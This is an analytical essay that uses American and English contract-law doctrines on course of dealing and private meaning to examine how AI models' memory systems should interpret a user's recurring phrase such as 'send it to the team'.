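# Course of dealing as evidence of a private shared vocabulary with an AI assistant

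## How a word can acquire a private meaning, and how an assistant remembers it

In contract law, a course of dealing is conduct in two parties' earlier transactions that fairly establishes a common basis for interpreting their words. Courts use it, among other things, to find that a word had a private meaning, one that the two parties gave it but speakers at large do not. Something similar may happen between a person and an AI assistant. The widely used assistants now keep notes on what their users have told them, and over months of work an ordinary word can come to refer to something quite specific.

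In a hypothetical case, a user tells an assistant eleven times in eight months to "send it to the team". Each time, the user means the same three colleagues, and the assistant sends the document to them. The company directory also has a forty-person mailing list called "Team". The user then has no occasion to use the phrase for six months, after which they give the same instruction again.

The assistant has to decide what the words mean now and what to do if it is unsure. The second question needs a separate answer because the first may yield only a probability, and the assistant must still send the document to somebody or hold it back. Some errors would also do more harm than others. A colleague left off the message can get the file ten minutes later, but nobody can take a confidential draft back out of forty inboxes.

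Lawyers make a similar distinction between interpretation and construction. In *Interpretation and Construction in Contract Law*, Klass (2018) says that interpretation identifies the meaning of words or actions, and construction identifies their legal effect. For instance, a court may read an ambiguous contract against the party who drafted it. This rule of construction doesn't require a finding about what either party meant. A rule that an assistant must ask before writing when it is unsure about the list of recipients would work the same way. Klass adds that although interpretation comes first when a court applies the law, a rule of construction has already determined which kind of meaning the court should look for.

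### Objective and subjective meaning

American courts commonly begin by saying that they seek the parties' intent. Nobody can observe intent directly, so a court works from what the parties said, wrote and did. It can look for subjective meaning, which is what the speaker intended to communicate or what the hearer took the words to mean, or for objective meaning, which is what a reasonable person would understand by them.

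In *Embry v. Hargadine, McKittrick Dry Goods Co.*, a Missouri case of 1907, an employee named Embry threatened to quit unless he got a new contract. The company's president, McKittrick, told him, "Go ahead, you're all right", and sent him back to work. The trial judge instructed the jury to find a contract only if both men had intended one. The appellate court held that this was an error. The contract was valid, whatever McKittrick privately intended, if a reasonable man would have taken his words as a promise of employment and Embry did take them that way.

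When both parties understood a word in the same unusual way, a purely objective rule could let a court hold them to a meaning that neither had in mind. Most American courts avoid this by following section 201 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential 1981 summary of American contract law. Klass summarizes the rule as applying the parties' subjective meaning when they shared one and the objective meaning when they did not, but admits that this is a little too simple.

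Past conduct is evidence under either heading. Eleven messages to the same three people are good evidence of what the user had in mind on those eleven occasions. They also bear on what a reasonable person who knows about them would understand. Klass distinguishes "plain meaning" from "use meaning". Plain meaning is what an experienced reader can get from a text with a dictionary, a knowledge of English and a general understanding of the social world. Use meaning is what a reasonable person would find in the words given the circumstances of their use. His example is a clause in a contract to repair a steam turbine, under which the repairer covers the owner's losses from "injury to property". The clause's plain meaning includes damage to the owner's own property, but the parties' past dealings could reasonably lead both of them to understand it as covering only the losses of third parties.

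"The team" depends on its circumstances even more than the turbine clause does. A stranger who knew only English could not name any of its members. With the company directory, the stranger would naturally take it to mean the list of forty. With the eleven earlier messages as well, the three colleagues would be the better reading, though the stranger might hesitate over the six months of silence. The result of the objective test therefore depends on how much the reasonable observer knows. The parties to a lawsuit can reconstruct the history from letters, invoices and testimony, but an assistant that has to act within seconds has only the part its memory system kept and can deliver.

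The main American provision on such evidence, section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), concerns transactions between parties, as its wording in Washington State Legislature's *Course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade* shows. A user who tells an assistant to send a file does not enter into a transaction with it, so the UCC does not govern the instruction. The provision is still useful for the "team" problem as a model of how to reason about what past conduct proves.

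### From conversation to memory entry

A language model on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. Developers therefore use software that stores text outside the model and adds it to the model's input later. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark on which many models misused such text, describes the usual design in a few lines of notation.

The process begins with extraction, in which software draws short statements out of a conversation, such as "the user is vegetarian". It may do so after every turn or once the session is over. Pulipaka and colleagues give Claude, Anthropic's assistant, as their example of extraction at the end of a session. Claude now adds to its memory during a chat, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, so a deadline mentioned in one conversation is already available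 in the next.

The software then stores the statements. For a user *u*, the memory is a set

*M*ᵤ = {*m*₁, …, *m*ₙ},

in which each *m* is a memory entry, a piece of text about the user. When the user opens a new session and types a query *q*, the assistant builds a prompt *p* by joining the memory to the query:

*p* = [*M*ᵤ ‖ *q*]

The double bar stands for concatenation, or placing one piece of text after another. The language model *f* then generates its response *y* from the combined text *p*, written *y* ~ *f*(· | *p*). In the running example, *q* is "send it to the team", and one entry might read "the user's team is" followed by three names. If that entry is missing and no other part of the system brings up the old chats, the prompt contains no trace of the eleven earlier uses.

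The simplest method is to put the whole memory into every conversation, and Pulipaka and colleagues report that many deployed systems do this. It suits small memories, such as those in their test cases, which hold between 4 and 16 entries. Larger memories need a search step to select what to include. Venkatachary (2026), in *Building Personal Intelligence*, explains that Gemini 3, a Google model, could take in a million tokens (fragments of words) at once, but that one user's emails and photos often exceed that limit by orders of magnitude. Gemini therefore searches the user's data and assembles the results in the model's working memory, a technique Google calls "context packing".

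ChatGPT is also selective, and according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it searches a user's history only when this is likely to improve the answer. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes two separate routes for Claude. Claude can draw on stored memory entries, and on paid plans it can also search the old conversations themselves. The user can see in the chat when Claude runs a search.

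These designs affect whether the assistant sees a private meaning when it needs it. If the whole memory goes into the prompt, the entry about the three colleagues is always present. If a search step comes first, the entry appears only when it is rated as relevant. The search may miss it because "send it to the team" is short, contains no names, and gives no sign that anything needs looking up. A search through past conversations can recover more than the entry can, including the dates and wording of the eleven instructions, but only if the assistant runs it.

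The wording of the entry also matters. From the same eleven messages, the software could write "the user often shares drafts with" the three colleagues, "the user works in a team of four", or "by 'the team' the user means" those three. Only the last of these records the meaning of a word. The first describes a habit, and the second gives a fact about an office that may go out of date when a new colleague arrives. None of them preserves the number of uses, the dates, or the kind of document the user was sending, all of which a court would want to know before finding a course of dealing.

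The user's wording can also disappear. Ellis (2026), in *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*, asked Gemini in Afrikaans to remember that she had two cats, and the information later appeared in English in the summary of her stored details. The translation does no harm in this case, but a private meaning belongs to a particular word, and a summary in other words may record the fact without linking it to that word.

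### What the user asked for and what the system inferred

Some memory entries exist because the user asked for them, and others because the software inferred them. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes how ChatGPT began with the first kind and later added the second. The first version, launched in April 2024, wrote its notes during the conversation and relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that composes a memory from many past chats without any request. A more capable version, released in 2026, can also revise entries as time passes, so that after July the planned trip to Singapore becomes a past one. That revision is possible because the trip has a date. An entry about who is on the team has no such date, and six months without a mention do not show whether it is still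 true.

OpenAI's labels only partly separate the two origins. ChatGPT's "saved memories" include details that the user explicitly asked it to remember and, where the feature is available, details that it saved unprompted as useful context. OpenAI treats information derived from chat history as a separate category and warns that it can change as the system updates what is most useful to remember. Claude also saves topics both on its own and when a user says "remember this", including the people in a user's work. One of Anthropic's examples comes close to the "team" case. A user explains once how a team defines its metrics, and Claude uses those definitions in every quarterly review it prepares afterwards. That user stated the private meaning outright, whereas the user in the "team" example never defined anything, so the meaning has to come from conduct.

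Google has kept the two kinds further apart. *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes one setting for information the user asked Gemini to save, such as not owning a car, and another for the feature that consults past chats. Google Cloud's *Configure personalization and memory* describes a similar division in Gemini Enterprise, the workplace edition, between learning from conversation history and saving memories on request. The consumer product's newer Memory summary combines both kinds. Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary*, found it sorted by subject, with categories such as relationships and work. The summary draws on connected apps as well as chats, and it included the cats that Ellis had asked Gemini to remember. Sorting by subject is convenient for a reader, but it does not by itself show whether an entry began as a request or a guess.

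The user also need not have chosen to turn memory on. Anthropic turns it on by default for individual accounts, and Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK* announced a release in which it was also on by default. The user in the example could have given all eleven instructions without knowing that the software was drawing conclusions from them.

The origin of a memory entry affects its weight. If the user had once typed "remember that 'the team' means these three", the entry would record the user's own definition, and the only doubt would be whether it still applied. An inferred entry is a conclusion about the user's habits, and the user may never have seen it. A court also draws conclusions from habits, but only after a dispute has arisen, with the underlying messages in evidence and both sides able to argue over them. An assistant's software draws its conclusion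 months earlier, with no one to contest it. In both ChatGPT and Claude, a memory entry can outlive the chat it came from, so a user who clears out old conversations may delete the evidence for an entry without deleting the entry itself.

Suppose the memory accurately links "the team" to the three colleagues. The assistant can also search the company directory, where "team" returns the list of forty. Both results go into the prompt alongside the instruction. Concatenating them gives neither priority, so which one the assistant uses depends on the model's training and any general instructions its developer has written.

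## What the law counts as a course of dealing

Section 1-303 of the UCC defines three kinds of conduct that bear on what an agreement means: conduct under the agreement in dispute, conduct under earlier agreements between the same parties, and conduct in the trade at large. It also gives a judge an order of priority for when two meanings compete, which the assistant's prompt lacks.

### Three kinds of conduct

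Conduct under the present agreement is a course of performance. Under section 1-303(a), as published by the New York State Senate, the agreement must involve "repeated occasions for performance by a party". The other party must know the nature of the performance, have an opportunity to object, and either accept the performance or acquiesce in it without objection. For example, a landlord who cashes twelve monthly rent cheques has had twelve opportunities to object.

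Under section 1-303(b), a course of dealing is a sequence of conduct in the same parties' previous transactions that a court can fairly regard as "establishing a common basis of understanding". A usage of trade, under section 1-303(c), is a practice that people in a place, vocation or trade follow so regularly that a party may expect it in the transaction at hand. It doesn't depend on the two parties' history, and the party relying on it must prove its existence and scope as facts.

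A teaching note in Open Casebook's *Interpretation* applies all three to the word "profits." A commercial lease sets the rent at 20 percent of the annual "profits" of the tenant's business, and the parties disagree over whether this means gross or net. If the tenant has always paid out of net profits under this lease and the landlord has never objected, that is a course of performance. Payments out of net profits under a previous lease between the same two parties would be a course of dealing, and a custom of the trade would be a usage.

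The official comments to the UCC, which explain its rules, restrict a course of dealing to what the parties did before the agreement. The comments add that conduct after the agreement may have an equivalent meaning, as course of performance (Hawaii State Legislature, *Comments to Official Text*). The line between the two is hard to draw when people deal with each other continuously, because a series of orders can look like separate contracts or like steps in one long arrangement. Judge Donohue (2015) concurred with the majority's result in *Glenn Distributors Corp. v. Reckitt Benckiser, LLC*, a Pennsylvania appeal about purchase orders, but thought that the parties' course of dealing, not their course of performance, had modified the orders.

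A user's history with an assistant raises the same difficulty. The user's instructions seem more like separate orders than parts of a single arrangement, because each is complete once the document has gone out and the next may concern different work. On that view, the eleven "send it to the team" messages are earlier dealings, and only what happens within the current task counts as course of performance. One could instead treat the eight months as a single arrangement under which the assistant performs repeatedly, which would make all eleven messages course of performance.

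### What past conduct can do to the parties' words

Section 1-303(d) allows a court to use each kind of conduct to find the meaning of an agreement. The conduct may give a specific term a particular meaning. For example, Farnsworth (1984), in *Unification of Sales Law*, cites an 1832 English case about a usage by which a "thousand" rabbits meant 1,200. Conduct may also supplement the terms by adding something the parties left unsaid, such as an agreement to arbitrate disputes, or qualify them by limiting what the parties did say. Farnsworth finds the idea of qualifying a term unclear, because conduct that limits a term may no longer be consistent with it.

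An assistant could do all of these things based on past sessions. It gives "the team" a particular meaning when it reads the phrase as three people. It supplements the instruction when it attaches the budget spreadsheet because the user has always wanted it attached, and qualifies the instruction when it leaves out one of the three colleagues because the draft discusses that person's salary. Only the first involves private meaning. The other two involve doing more or less than the instruction literally requires, and a memory entry that records a word's meaning doesn't support either.

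The usual defence of such evidence is that it reduces the cost of specifying everything in the contract. *Custom in the Courts* (Bernstein, 2015), an empirical study of trade usage cases from 1970 to 2007, reports this argument. Merchants who have settled a point in practice need not write it out again. Similarly, a user who types "the team" instead of three names saves a few seconds each time.

When the different kinds of evidence point in different directions, section 1-303(e) tells the court first to read them as consistent with each other if it reasonably can. Only if that fails does the ranking apply:

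express terms > course of performance > course of dealing > usage of trade

The Restatement has a similar but less strict scheme. Under section 202(5), as Open Casebook reproduces it, the preferred interpretation is one that makes the parties' words consistent with all three kinds of conduct. Section 203(b) uses the same order as the UCC, but gives one kind of evidence "greater weight" than another where the UCC has it "prevail". The commentary on section 203 limits these preferences to a choice among reasonable interpretations and adds that they don't override evidence of what the parties actually meant. Section 202(4) has a separate rule for course of performance, to which a court gives "great weight" if the other party accepted it or acquiesced in it.

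Performance ranks so high because the parties know best what they meant. According to the official comments published by the Hawaii State Legislature, their action under the agreement is the best indication of that meaning. A course of dealing is weaker evidence because the parties may have changed their minds between contracts. A usage is weaker still because it shows only how other people in the same line of business talk and act.

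These ideas also apply outside American sales law. Section 223 of the Restatement has a course of dealing rule analogous to the UCC's, and Farnsworth notes that the principles extend by analogy to noncommercial contracts. Article 9 of the United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Sale of Goods (CISG) binds the parties to "any practices which they have established between themselves". The UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international commercial contracts, contain an almost identical provision. Neither article specifies how many transactions establish a practice.

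Express terms take priority over past conduct, but courts have disagreed about when the two conflict. Farnsworth compares two cases. In one, an oil company's contract with a service station allowed either side to end it on 90 days' notice. The operator offered evidence of an industry custom of renewing such contracts unless the station had failed to meet its obligations. A New York court excluded the evidence because the contract covered termination completely. In the other, *Columbia Nitrogen v. Royster*, a buyer had agreed to buy at least 31,000 tons of phosphate a year. After prices fell, the buyer offered evidence that people in the fertilizer business treated such figures as projections to be adjusted to the market. A federal appeals court held that the trial judge should have admitted the evidence because the contract didn't address adjustments in a falling market. Both courts asked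 whether the evidence was consistent with the contract, but Farnsworth argues that they applied this test inconsistently.

"Send it to the team" is an easier case, because "the team" could mean either three people or forty. If the user wrote "send it to everyone on the Team list", the words would no longer allow both readings. They would be an express term, which the earlier messages cannot override. The parties to a contract may likewise depart from their earlier pattern whenever they choose.

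The company directory is not an express term, because the user didn't mention it. It could be evidence of a usage at that workplace, but only if people there regularly say "the team" to mean the list of forty, and a list called "Team" doesn't prove that they do. Even if they do, a course of dealing ranks above a usage, so "the team" would still mean the three colleagues if the eleven messages amount to a course of dealing.

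### How many occasions are enough

A single occasion is not enough to establish a course of dealing. The UCC's official comments state this rule for course of performance, and American courts have said the same of course of dealing. Farnsworth cites a Montana decision in which holding and paying one cheque did not count as a sequence of conduct, and an annotation in the Wisconsin Statutes records a federal ruling that one incident did not make a course of dealing. Neither the UCC nor the Restatement specifies how many occasions are enough.

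Two occasions were enough in *Nanakuli*, a case about asphalt in Hawaii. In 1969 Shell agreed to supply a paving company, Nanakuli, at "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery". In January 1974 it raised the price from $44 to $76 a ton. Nanakuli had already committed to jobs that would use 7,200 tons, with bids based on the old price. It argued that Shell had to honour that price for those jobs, a practice the trade called price protection. Shell had done this for the only two earlier increases under the contract, in 1970 and 1971, keeping the old price for four months and then for three.

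Shell replied that these were favours, that is, waivers of its right to the posted price. Hoffman (1981), writing for a federal appeals court in *Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company, Inc*, held that a jury could reasonably see them as a course of performance. There were only two, but no other occasion before 1974 had called for such conduct. In a 1970 letter, a Shell official who had negotiated the contract also wrote of the need to "bargain" over the extent of the protection, which people don't usually do over a pure favour. The court reinstated the jury's award of $220,800, relying also on strong evidence that other suppliers to Hawaii's paving trade routinely gave the same protection.

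*Nanakuli* suggests counting how many times the parties followed the pattern out of the times they could have. *Schulze and Burch* can be read the same way. Schulze, a biscuit maker, ordered 40,000 pounds of apple powder by telephone, and the seller's broker sent a written confirmation with a clause requiring arbitration of all disputes. Schulze later sued, alleging that stems and wood splinters in the powder had clogged its machinery. The broker had sent the same clause in each of nine earlier transactions, and Schulze had never objected. Eschbach (1987), in *Schulze and Burch Biscuit Company v. Tree Top, Inc*, held that the clause could not have unfairly surprised Schulze in the tenth confirmation and was therefore part of the contract.

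In the same case, Schulze's purchase order stated that the buyer would accept no terms but its own. Schulze had sent that document in only two of the nine earlier transactions. In the other seven, as in the tenth, it had given the broker only the order's number. The court held that two out of nine did not put the seller on notice of wording it hadn't seen in the tenth. Two occasions had been enough in the Hawaii case, but they were too few in the apple powder case, where the buyer had not sent the order in seven other transactions.

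English judges have also refused to infer a term from only a few past dealings. In *Hollier v Rambler Motors* (1972), a customer had used a garage three or four times in five years and had sometimes signed a form excluding the garage's liability for fire. He then arranged another repair by telephone, and a fire at the garage damaged his car. The Court of Appeal held that the earlier visits did not bring the exclusion into the new oral contract, since they were too infrequent for either side to assume the form applied.

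Even a long history of transactions may not establish a course of dealing. Open Casebook's *Article 2 of the UCC* includes *Dorton v. Collins & Aikman*, in which a carpet retailer had placed more than 55 orders and the parties still disputed whether an arbitration clause applied. Eschbach lists it among the decisions in which the answer depends on the circumstances of each case. In *Step-Saver Data Sys., Inc. v. Wyse Tech*, a software buyer had received 142 copies of a program, each in a box printed with a licence that disclaimed most warranties. Judge Wisdom (1991) rejected the trial judge's view that the licence governed the sale. The seller's repeated delivery of the form was not a course of dealing on warranties, because the parties had never before had occasion to do anything about them.

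*Columbia Nitrogen* had the kind of history that *Step-Saver* lacked. In earlier years the roles were reversed, with Columbia selling nitrogen to Royster. Over about six years the two companies had repeatedly departed from the prices and amounts in their contracts, and on four occasions Royster had taken none of the nitrogen it had contracted for. This was evidence of how both companies treated a stated quantity when it became inconvenient. The evidence was stronger because Royster, which now wanted the quantity enforced, had benefited from the earlier departures.

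Courts also demand more evidence when a party stands to lose something important. In *Schubtex Inc v Allen Snyder Inc* (1979), the trial court had found an agreement to arbitrate solely from the parties' earlier dealings. The New York Court of Appeals accepted that such dealings were relevant but held that these did not show agreement. Because someone who agrees to arbitrate gives up the right to go to court, the judges wanted evidence of an express intention to do so. McGowan (2002) quotes a similar point about trade usage, that recognising one involves a normative judgment about which facts are likely to show a common intention. A court still has to make that judgment however many earlier dealings there were.

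Eleven messages in eight months, all to the same three people, would therefore compare well with the reported cases. The history is longer than Schulze's and contains no contrary examples. If one of the eleven had also gone to a fourth colleague, a rule in the official comments on trade usage would be sensible to apply by analogy. When people have not settled the exact extent of a usage, the party relying on it is still entitled to the minimum that the evidence shows. The history would then still support sending the file to the three people who received it every time.

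### Cases about words and cases about clauses

Most of the cases with useful counts (*Schulze*, *Hollier*, *Step-Saver*, *Dorton* and *Schubtex*) concern whether a clause had become part of the contract, not what the clause meant. The clause in *Schulze*, the apple powder case, called for arbitration "in the usual manner", but nine repetitions had not given those words a specific meaning. The broker testified that he had probably copied them from another form, and that the trade association he had in mind was in Hamburg. The court had to rely on his testimony and a federal statute to determine who would arbitrate and where.

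*Nanakuli* and *Columbia Nitrogen* are closer to disputes about meaning, because each concerned what a price or quantity term required. One of Nanakuli's officers testified that the parties had understood the price to be "posted price as bid", so that "at time of delivery" did not quite mean what it appeared to. Hoffman treated price protection as an exception to the price term that did not negate it altogether, which qualifies the term as much as it interprets it.

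The clearest cases on the meaning of words mostly rest on usage of trade. Farnsworth's list includes the rabbit case, a contract for "minimum 50% protein" that 49.5 percent satisfied, and one in which "United Kingdom" included the Irish Free State. In each, a whole trade had given the expression its unusual sense. Past dealings between two parties have also helped to interpret words, as with the "injury to property" clause in the steam turbine contract that Klass discusses. But that example doesn't show how many dealings would have been enough, either.

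It is unclear whether a private meaning should need more occasions than an extra clause or fewer. An argument for fewer is that the user gives up no right when an assistant reads "the team" in the way the user has always meant it, so the New York judges' worry about losing access to a court does not apply. On the other hand, a clause can enter a contract because a party had notice of it, even if nobody at the company ever read it, so nine unread forms might be enough. A shared meaning requires an understanding that both sides have, or could reasonably take each other to have, and repeated misunderstandings do not create one.

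The same conduct may also fit more than one meaning. In *Joyner v. Adams*, a North Carolina case reprinted by Open Casebook, a lease required a developer to develop land by a certain date. The owner thought this meant that construction of the buildings must at least have begun by then. The developer thought it was enough to subdivide the land and prepare it for building, and he showed that people in the local property market called a lot "developed" once it had water and sewer lines and was ready to build on. The owner pointed to what the parties had done after signing, but the appeal judges said that much of the evidence could support more than one inference.

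The eleven messages are good evidence of whether the term means three people or forty, because the outcomes would have been very different. But if the same three people worked on the project throughout, the messages cannot show whether it means "these three individuals" or "whoever is working on my project", since the recipients would have been the same all eleven times. More messages would not help until somebody joined or left the project.

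### The assistant's evidence in the same three categories

Within a running task, a correction followed by accepted results is the closest equivalent to a course of performance. Suppose a user asks for a series of five updates, each to go to "the team". The assistant addresses the first to the list of forty, and the user changes the recipients to three names before it goes out. The assistant addresses the next three updates to those three people, with their names visible, and the user approves them. The correction is better evidence than acquiescence because the user has said outright what the phrase means. The three approvals confirm that the assistant understood. For the fifth update, this history should outweigh anything from last spring, as it would in court, because it comes from the same task and is only minutes old.

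Earlier sessions resemble a course of dealing, but a court would examine the transactions themselves, while the assistant may have only a summary of them. The UCC requires conduct that helps to interpret the parties' expressions, so the sessions matter only if they link a phrase to an action. If a user worded eleven requests differently and the assistant emailed the same three colleagues each time, that would be evidence of a habit but hardly any evidence of what "team" means.

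Professional jargon resembles usage of trade. When an editor asks an assistant to remove the widow on page six, the assistant can tell that the editor means a stray line of type, even if they have never worked together. The main difficulty in law is deciding whom a usage covers. Under section 1-303(d), a usage counts if it belongs to the trade in which the parties are engaged, or if they know or should know of it. Farnsworth describes a case in which a court held a fabric buyer to a trade association's definition of "first quality", though the buyer was not a member and did not know the usage. Courts have excused some newcomers, including a painting contractor on its first substantial subcontract. They usually excuse outsiders. One court refused to hold a plumber to the local usage of real estate brokers, and another refused to hold a retail customer to the usages of film processors.

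An English court excused a bank because a banker cannot know the customs of "every one of the thousands of trades" whose deals it finances. A language model trained on the writing of all those trades, by contrast, may recognise a technical sense of a word that its user has never met, so it risks reading a layperson's words as an expert's. The model therefore needs to interpret words in light of the user's trade, and a memory entry about the user's occupation may help more than any number of entries about particular words.

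### When silence counts as acquiescence

The definition of course of performance requires the silent party to have known about the performance and had an opportunity to object, but the definition of course of dealing mentions neither requirement. Farnsworth explains that this seldom matters because a party "could not help but be aware" of its own earlier dealings. A merchant, for example, signs the orders, receives the goods and pays the bills. It would also be hard to show the "common basis of understanding" that the definition of course of dealing requires if one party didn't know what the other was doing.

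A user can easily be unaware of how an assistant has interpreted an instruction. Suppose the user in the "team" example never looked at the list of recipients. After each instruction the assistant replied "Sent to the team", and the user moved on. That reply doesn't reveal how the assistant interpreted "the team", because it would have been the same if the file had gone to all forty people. The user's silence after eleven such replies shows that the user was content for the file to go to the team, but not that the user accepted the three names.

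The Restatement's commentary supports the same conclusion. Under comment g to section 202, which Open Casebook reproduces, the rule giving great weight to performance does not apply to "action of one party only". If the user saw nothing, the choice of recipients was the assistant's action alone. Comment g also denies weight to self-serving conduct, which is what a company would be relying on if it blamed the user for a misdirected file and cited the assistant's own earlier choices as proof of what the user meant. The memory system has the same problem if an entry rests on the assistant's guesses and then guides its next guess, because each new message adds to the count without adding evidence of what the user meant.

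An illustration to comment g gives an example of better evidence. A company agrees to pay monthly royalties for a secret antiseptic formula. After fifty years, medical journals have published the formula, but the company keeps paying for another 25 years before arguing that its duty to pay ended when the formula stopped being secret. Its conduct "strongly negates" that argument. The company knew every month what it was paying and could have stopped, and every payment went against its own interest. Stopping as soon as the formula was published would not have shown how the company understood the agreement, since it had a financial reason to stop anyway.

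Open Casebook's *Parol evidence rule* gives another illustration. An employer hires someone orally, and the employee at once sends him a letter setting out the terms as the employee understands them. The employer doesn't answer, but he knows how the employee understands the deal and accepts the work. His acquiescence counts as assent to the letter's terms, even if the letter isn't entirely accurate, because the letter told him what the employee thought they had agreed. An assistant's equivalent would be a confirmation that lists the three names.

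The UCC's wording gives only limited support to the objection that careless users deserve little sympathy because they could easily have checked the sent folder. For trade usage, section 1-303(d) covers practices of which the parties "are or should be aware". For course of performance, section 1-303(a) requires knowledge, which the UCC elsewhere defines as actual knowledge. The drafters used the looser standard elsewhere in the same section but did not apply it to course of performance.

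Eschbach's opinion suggests a workable middle position, which is to require that the user could see how the assistant had read the words. The court found ample notice because Schulze, the buyer, had received nine confirmations with the clause on their face, and it did not ask whether anyone there had actually read them. But it did not hold the seller to wording in a purchase order that the seller had never received in that transaction. By the same reasoning, a user who sees three names beside the "send" button and presses it without reading them has had a fair chance to object. Names in a folder that the user must go and open are more like the missing purchase order. This test is looser than actual knowledge, and it suits a low-risk message better than a confidential one.

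The user may also learn about the recipients in other ways, such as when all three colleagues reply with comments on the draft. Those replies don't prove that nobody else received it, but if drafts had been going to forty people by mistake, at least one of them would probably have sent a puzzled reply over eleven occasions. If the user then repeats the instruction in the same words, their failure to object starts to count as evidence that they accept the assistant's interpretation.

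So only the messages whose recipients the user could see should be compared with the occasions in the court cases, and there may be well under eleven of them. If the assistant began displaying the names with the ninth message, the user could see them for only three messages. Three out of three may still be enough, as two out of two were in *Nanakuli*. A user who looked at the names only once has not taken part in a course of performance. Under comment g, though, going along with the assistant's reading that one time may still be evidence against the user, because it tends to show that the user knew, or had reason to know, what the assistant took "the team" to mean.

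## Whether two parties may give a common word an uncommon meaning

Some judges have held that when a word has a clear ordinary meaning, two parties may not prove that they meant something else by it, however good their evidence. Under this view, a court would not consider even a long record of consistent use. Its best-known statement comes from a Massachusetts land case of 1891.

### Five hundred feet and a hundred inches

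George Goode agreed orally to sell Patrick Riley a lot on Summer Street in Lowell. They visited it together and saw the board fence that marked its rear line. The deed, however, described the lot and about 1,031 square feet of land that Goode didn't own beyond the fence. Both men believed the deed described only what they had seen, and neither noticed the mistake for at least two months.

In *Goode v. Riley*, Holmes said that a court could not simply read the deed as stopping at the fence, because two parties cannot prove "a mere private convention" to give words an uncommon meaning. He thought allowing such proof would create too great a risk of people claiming that by 500 feet they had meant 100 inches, or that by the Bunker Hill Monument they had meant the Old South Church.

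The court still upheld Goode's right to have the deed reformed, that is, corrected to match the sale the two men had agreed on. Riley had objected that both of them intended the deed to contain exactly the words it did. Holmes replied that they had both been wrong about what those words described, and that a court could hear oral evidence of such a mistake.

Holmes therefore gave effect to the parties' shared understanding by correcting the deed, not by reading it in an unusual way. The choice of method affected outsiders, because until a court corrected the deed, a later buyer who knew nothing of the mistake could have held Goode to its words. The evidence was also unusually strong, since the trial judge had found the facts proved beyond a reasonable doubt, a higher standard than civil courts normally require.

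Later writers argued over the same example. Cunningham, in *Contract Interpretation 2.0* (2017), quotes Samuel Williston and Arthur Corbin, the two most influential twentieth-century American authorities on contracts. Williston agreed with Holmes about private conventions but thought that a local or technical usage might make 500 feet mean 100 inches. Corbin's treatise has no such restriction, so parties can make white mean black, and the monument can signify the church.

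Williston's position makes the number of speakers decisive. There is some sense in this, because a whole trade can supply witnesses with no stake in the lawsuit, and a stranger can learn its vocabulary by asking around. A convention between two people has neither safeguard. But that is a reason to examine the evidence carefully, and a much weaker one when the two people left records of their usage from before the dispute.

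The Restatement (Second) follows Corbin. Section 212(1), which Open Casebook reproduces, covers integrated agreements, those the parties have put into final written form. A court interprets even these "in the light of the circumstances". According to the commentary on section 202 in Open Casebook's *Contract Law*, those circumstances include the entire situation as it appeared to the parties.

An illustration to section 212 applies this to a secret code. Two people who trade shares with each other agree orally to conceal their dealings by using "buy" to mean "sell" and "sell" to mean "buy". One of them sends a written offer to "sell" certain shares, and the other accepts. The oral agreement binds them, so the person who offered to "sell" must buy.

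Nobody could discover this code by studying the offer. Palmer (1966), in *The Effect of Misunderstanding on Contract Formation and Reformation*, criticised Corbin and a draft of the Restatement for refusing to accept that words such as "eight hundred dollars" may have only one reasonable meaning in the circumstances. But Palmer was writing about people who had misunderstood each other, where the ordinary meaning protects the one who relied on it. The two share traders understood each other, so holding them to the ordinary meaning of "sell" would protect neither, although it might protect a broker who saw the offer and didn't know the code.

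### The private dictionary in English law

English courts generally refuse to consider prior negotiations when they interpret a contract, but they accept proof of a private vocabulary. Lord Hoffmann explained how these two rules fit together in the House of Lords' *Chartbrook Ltd v Persimmon Homes Ltd* (2009). A landowner and a developer disagreed over a payment that their contract defined badly. The developer calculated it as £897,051 and the landowner as £4,484,862. The developer wanted to rely on letters from the negotiations, but the Lords kept the rule against using them. The developer still won because the landowner's interpretation made no commercial sense.

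Under the private dictionary principle, parties may always prove that they habitually used words in an unconventional sense, to support an argument that the same words in their contract have a similar sense. Lord Hoffmann compared this to proving the usage of a trade or a religious sect, and referred to *Shore v Wilson* (1842), which Holmes had cited against private conventions. The usage may come from the negotiations or any other occasion, since the court treats it only as evidence of a shared vocabulary.

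The principle thus requires a habit and an unconventional sense. Lord Hoffmann disapproved of Mr Justice Kerr's earlier decision in *The Karen Oltmann* (1976) because of the second requirement. The case concerned a ship on a two-year charter. One clause allowed the charterers to return it "after 12 months' trading" if they gave three months' notice. This could mean that they could return it only when the twelve months ended, or at any time during the second year.

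Kerr looked at the telexes in which the parties had discussed break clauses of various lengths. They had used "after" to mean "on the expiry of", and he concluded that they had in effect given the word their own dictionary meaning. Lord Hoffmann disagreed. Both senses of "after" were conventional, so the telexes were not evidence of a private vocabulary and only helped the judge choose between them. If that were enough, he thought, the exception would destroy the rule against using negotiations.

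This distinction has the odd result that a party who claims that "after" meant "before" may use the telexes to prove a private code, while a party with a much more plausible claim about an ordinary sense may not. The reason is that almost any bundle of negotiating letters will contain something that favours one ordinary sense over another, but few will show a consistent code. Courts therefore admit little evidence under an exception for codes, but would have to admit a great deal if the exception covered every ambiguous word.

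A party who cannot use the negotiations to interpret the contract may still use them in two other ways. One is rectification, the English equivalent of the remedy that Goode obtained. The party must show that

- both sides had a common intention about the matter in question,
- they had outwardly expressed their agreement on it,
- the intention continued until they signed the document, and
- the document failed by mistake to reflect it.

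Kerr had thought that rectification was unavailable in a case like the charter's because the parties had chosen the words they intended. Lord Hoffmann rejected this because a court may also rectify a document when the parties chose its words deliberately but were mistaken about what those words meant. Holmes had given Riley much the same answer in 1891.

The other is estoppel by convention, which leaves the document as it is but prevents a party from going back on an assumption that both sides shared. If the shipowner and the charterers negotiated on the assumption that "after" meant "on the expiry of", a court may stop either of them from arguing that it meant something else. Lord Hoffmann called the two doctrines safety devices. Both start from the premise that the contract, correctly interpreted, does not mean what the party wants it to mean. The party must therefore plead the doctrine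 specifically and prove it clearly.

### A presumption in favour of ordinary language

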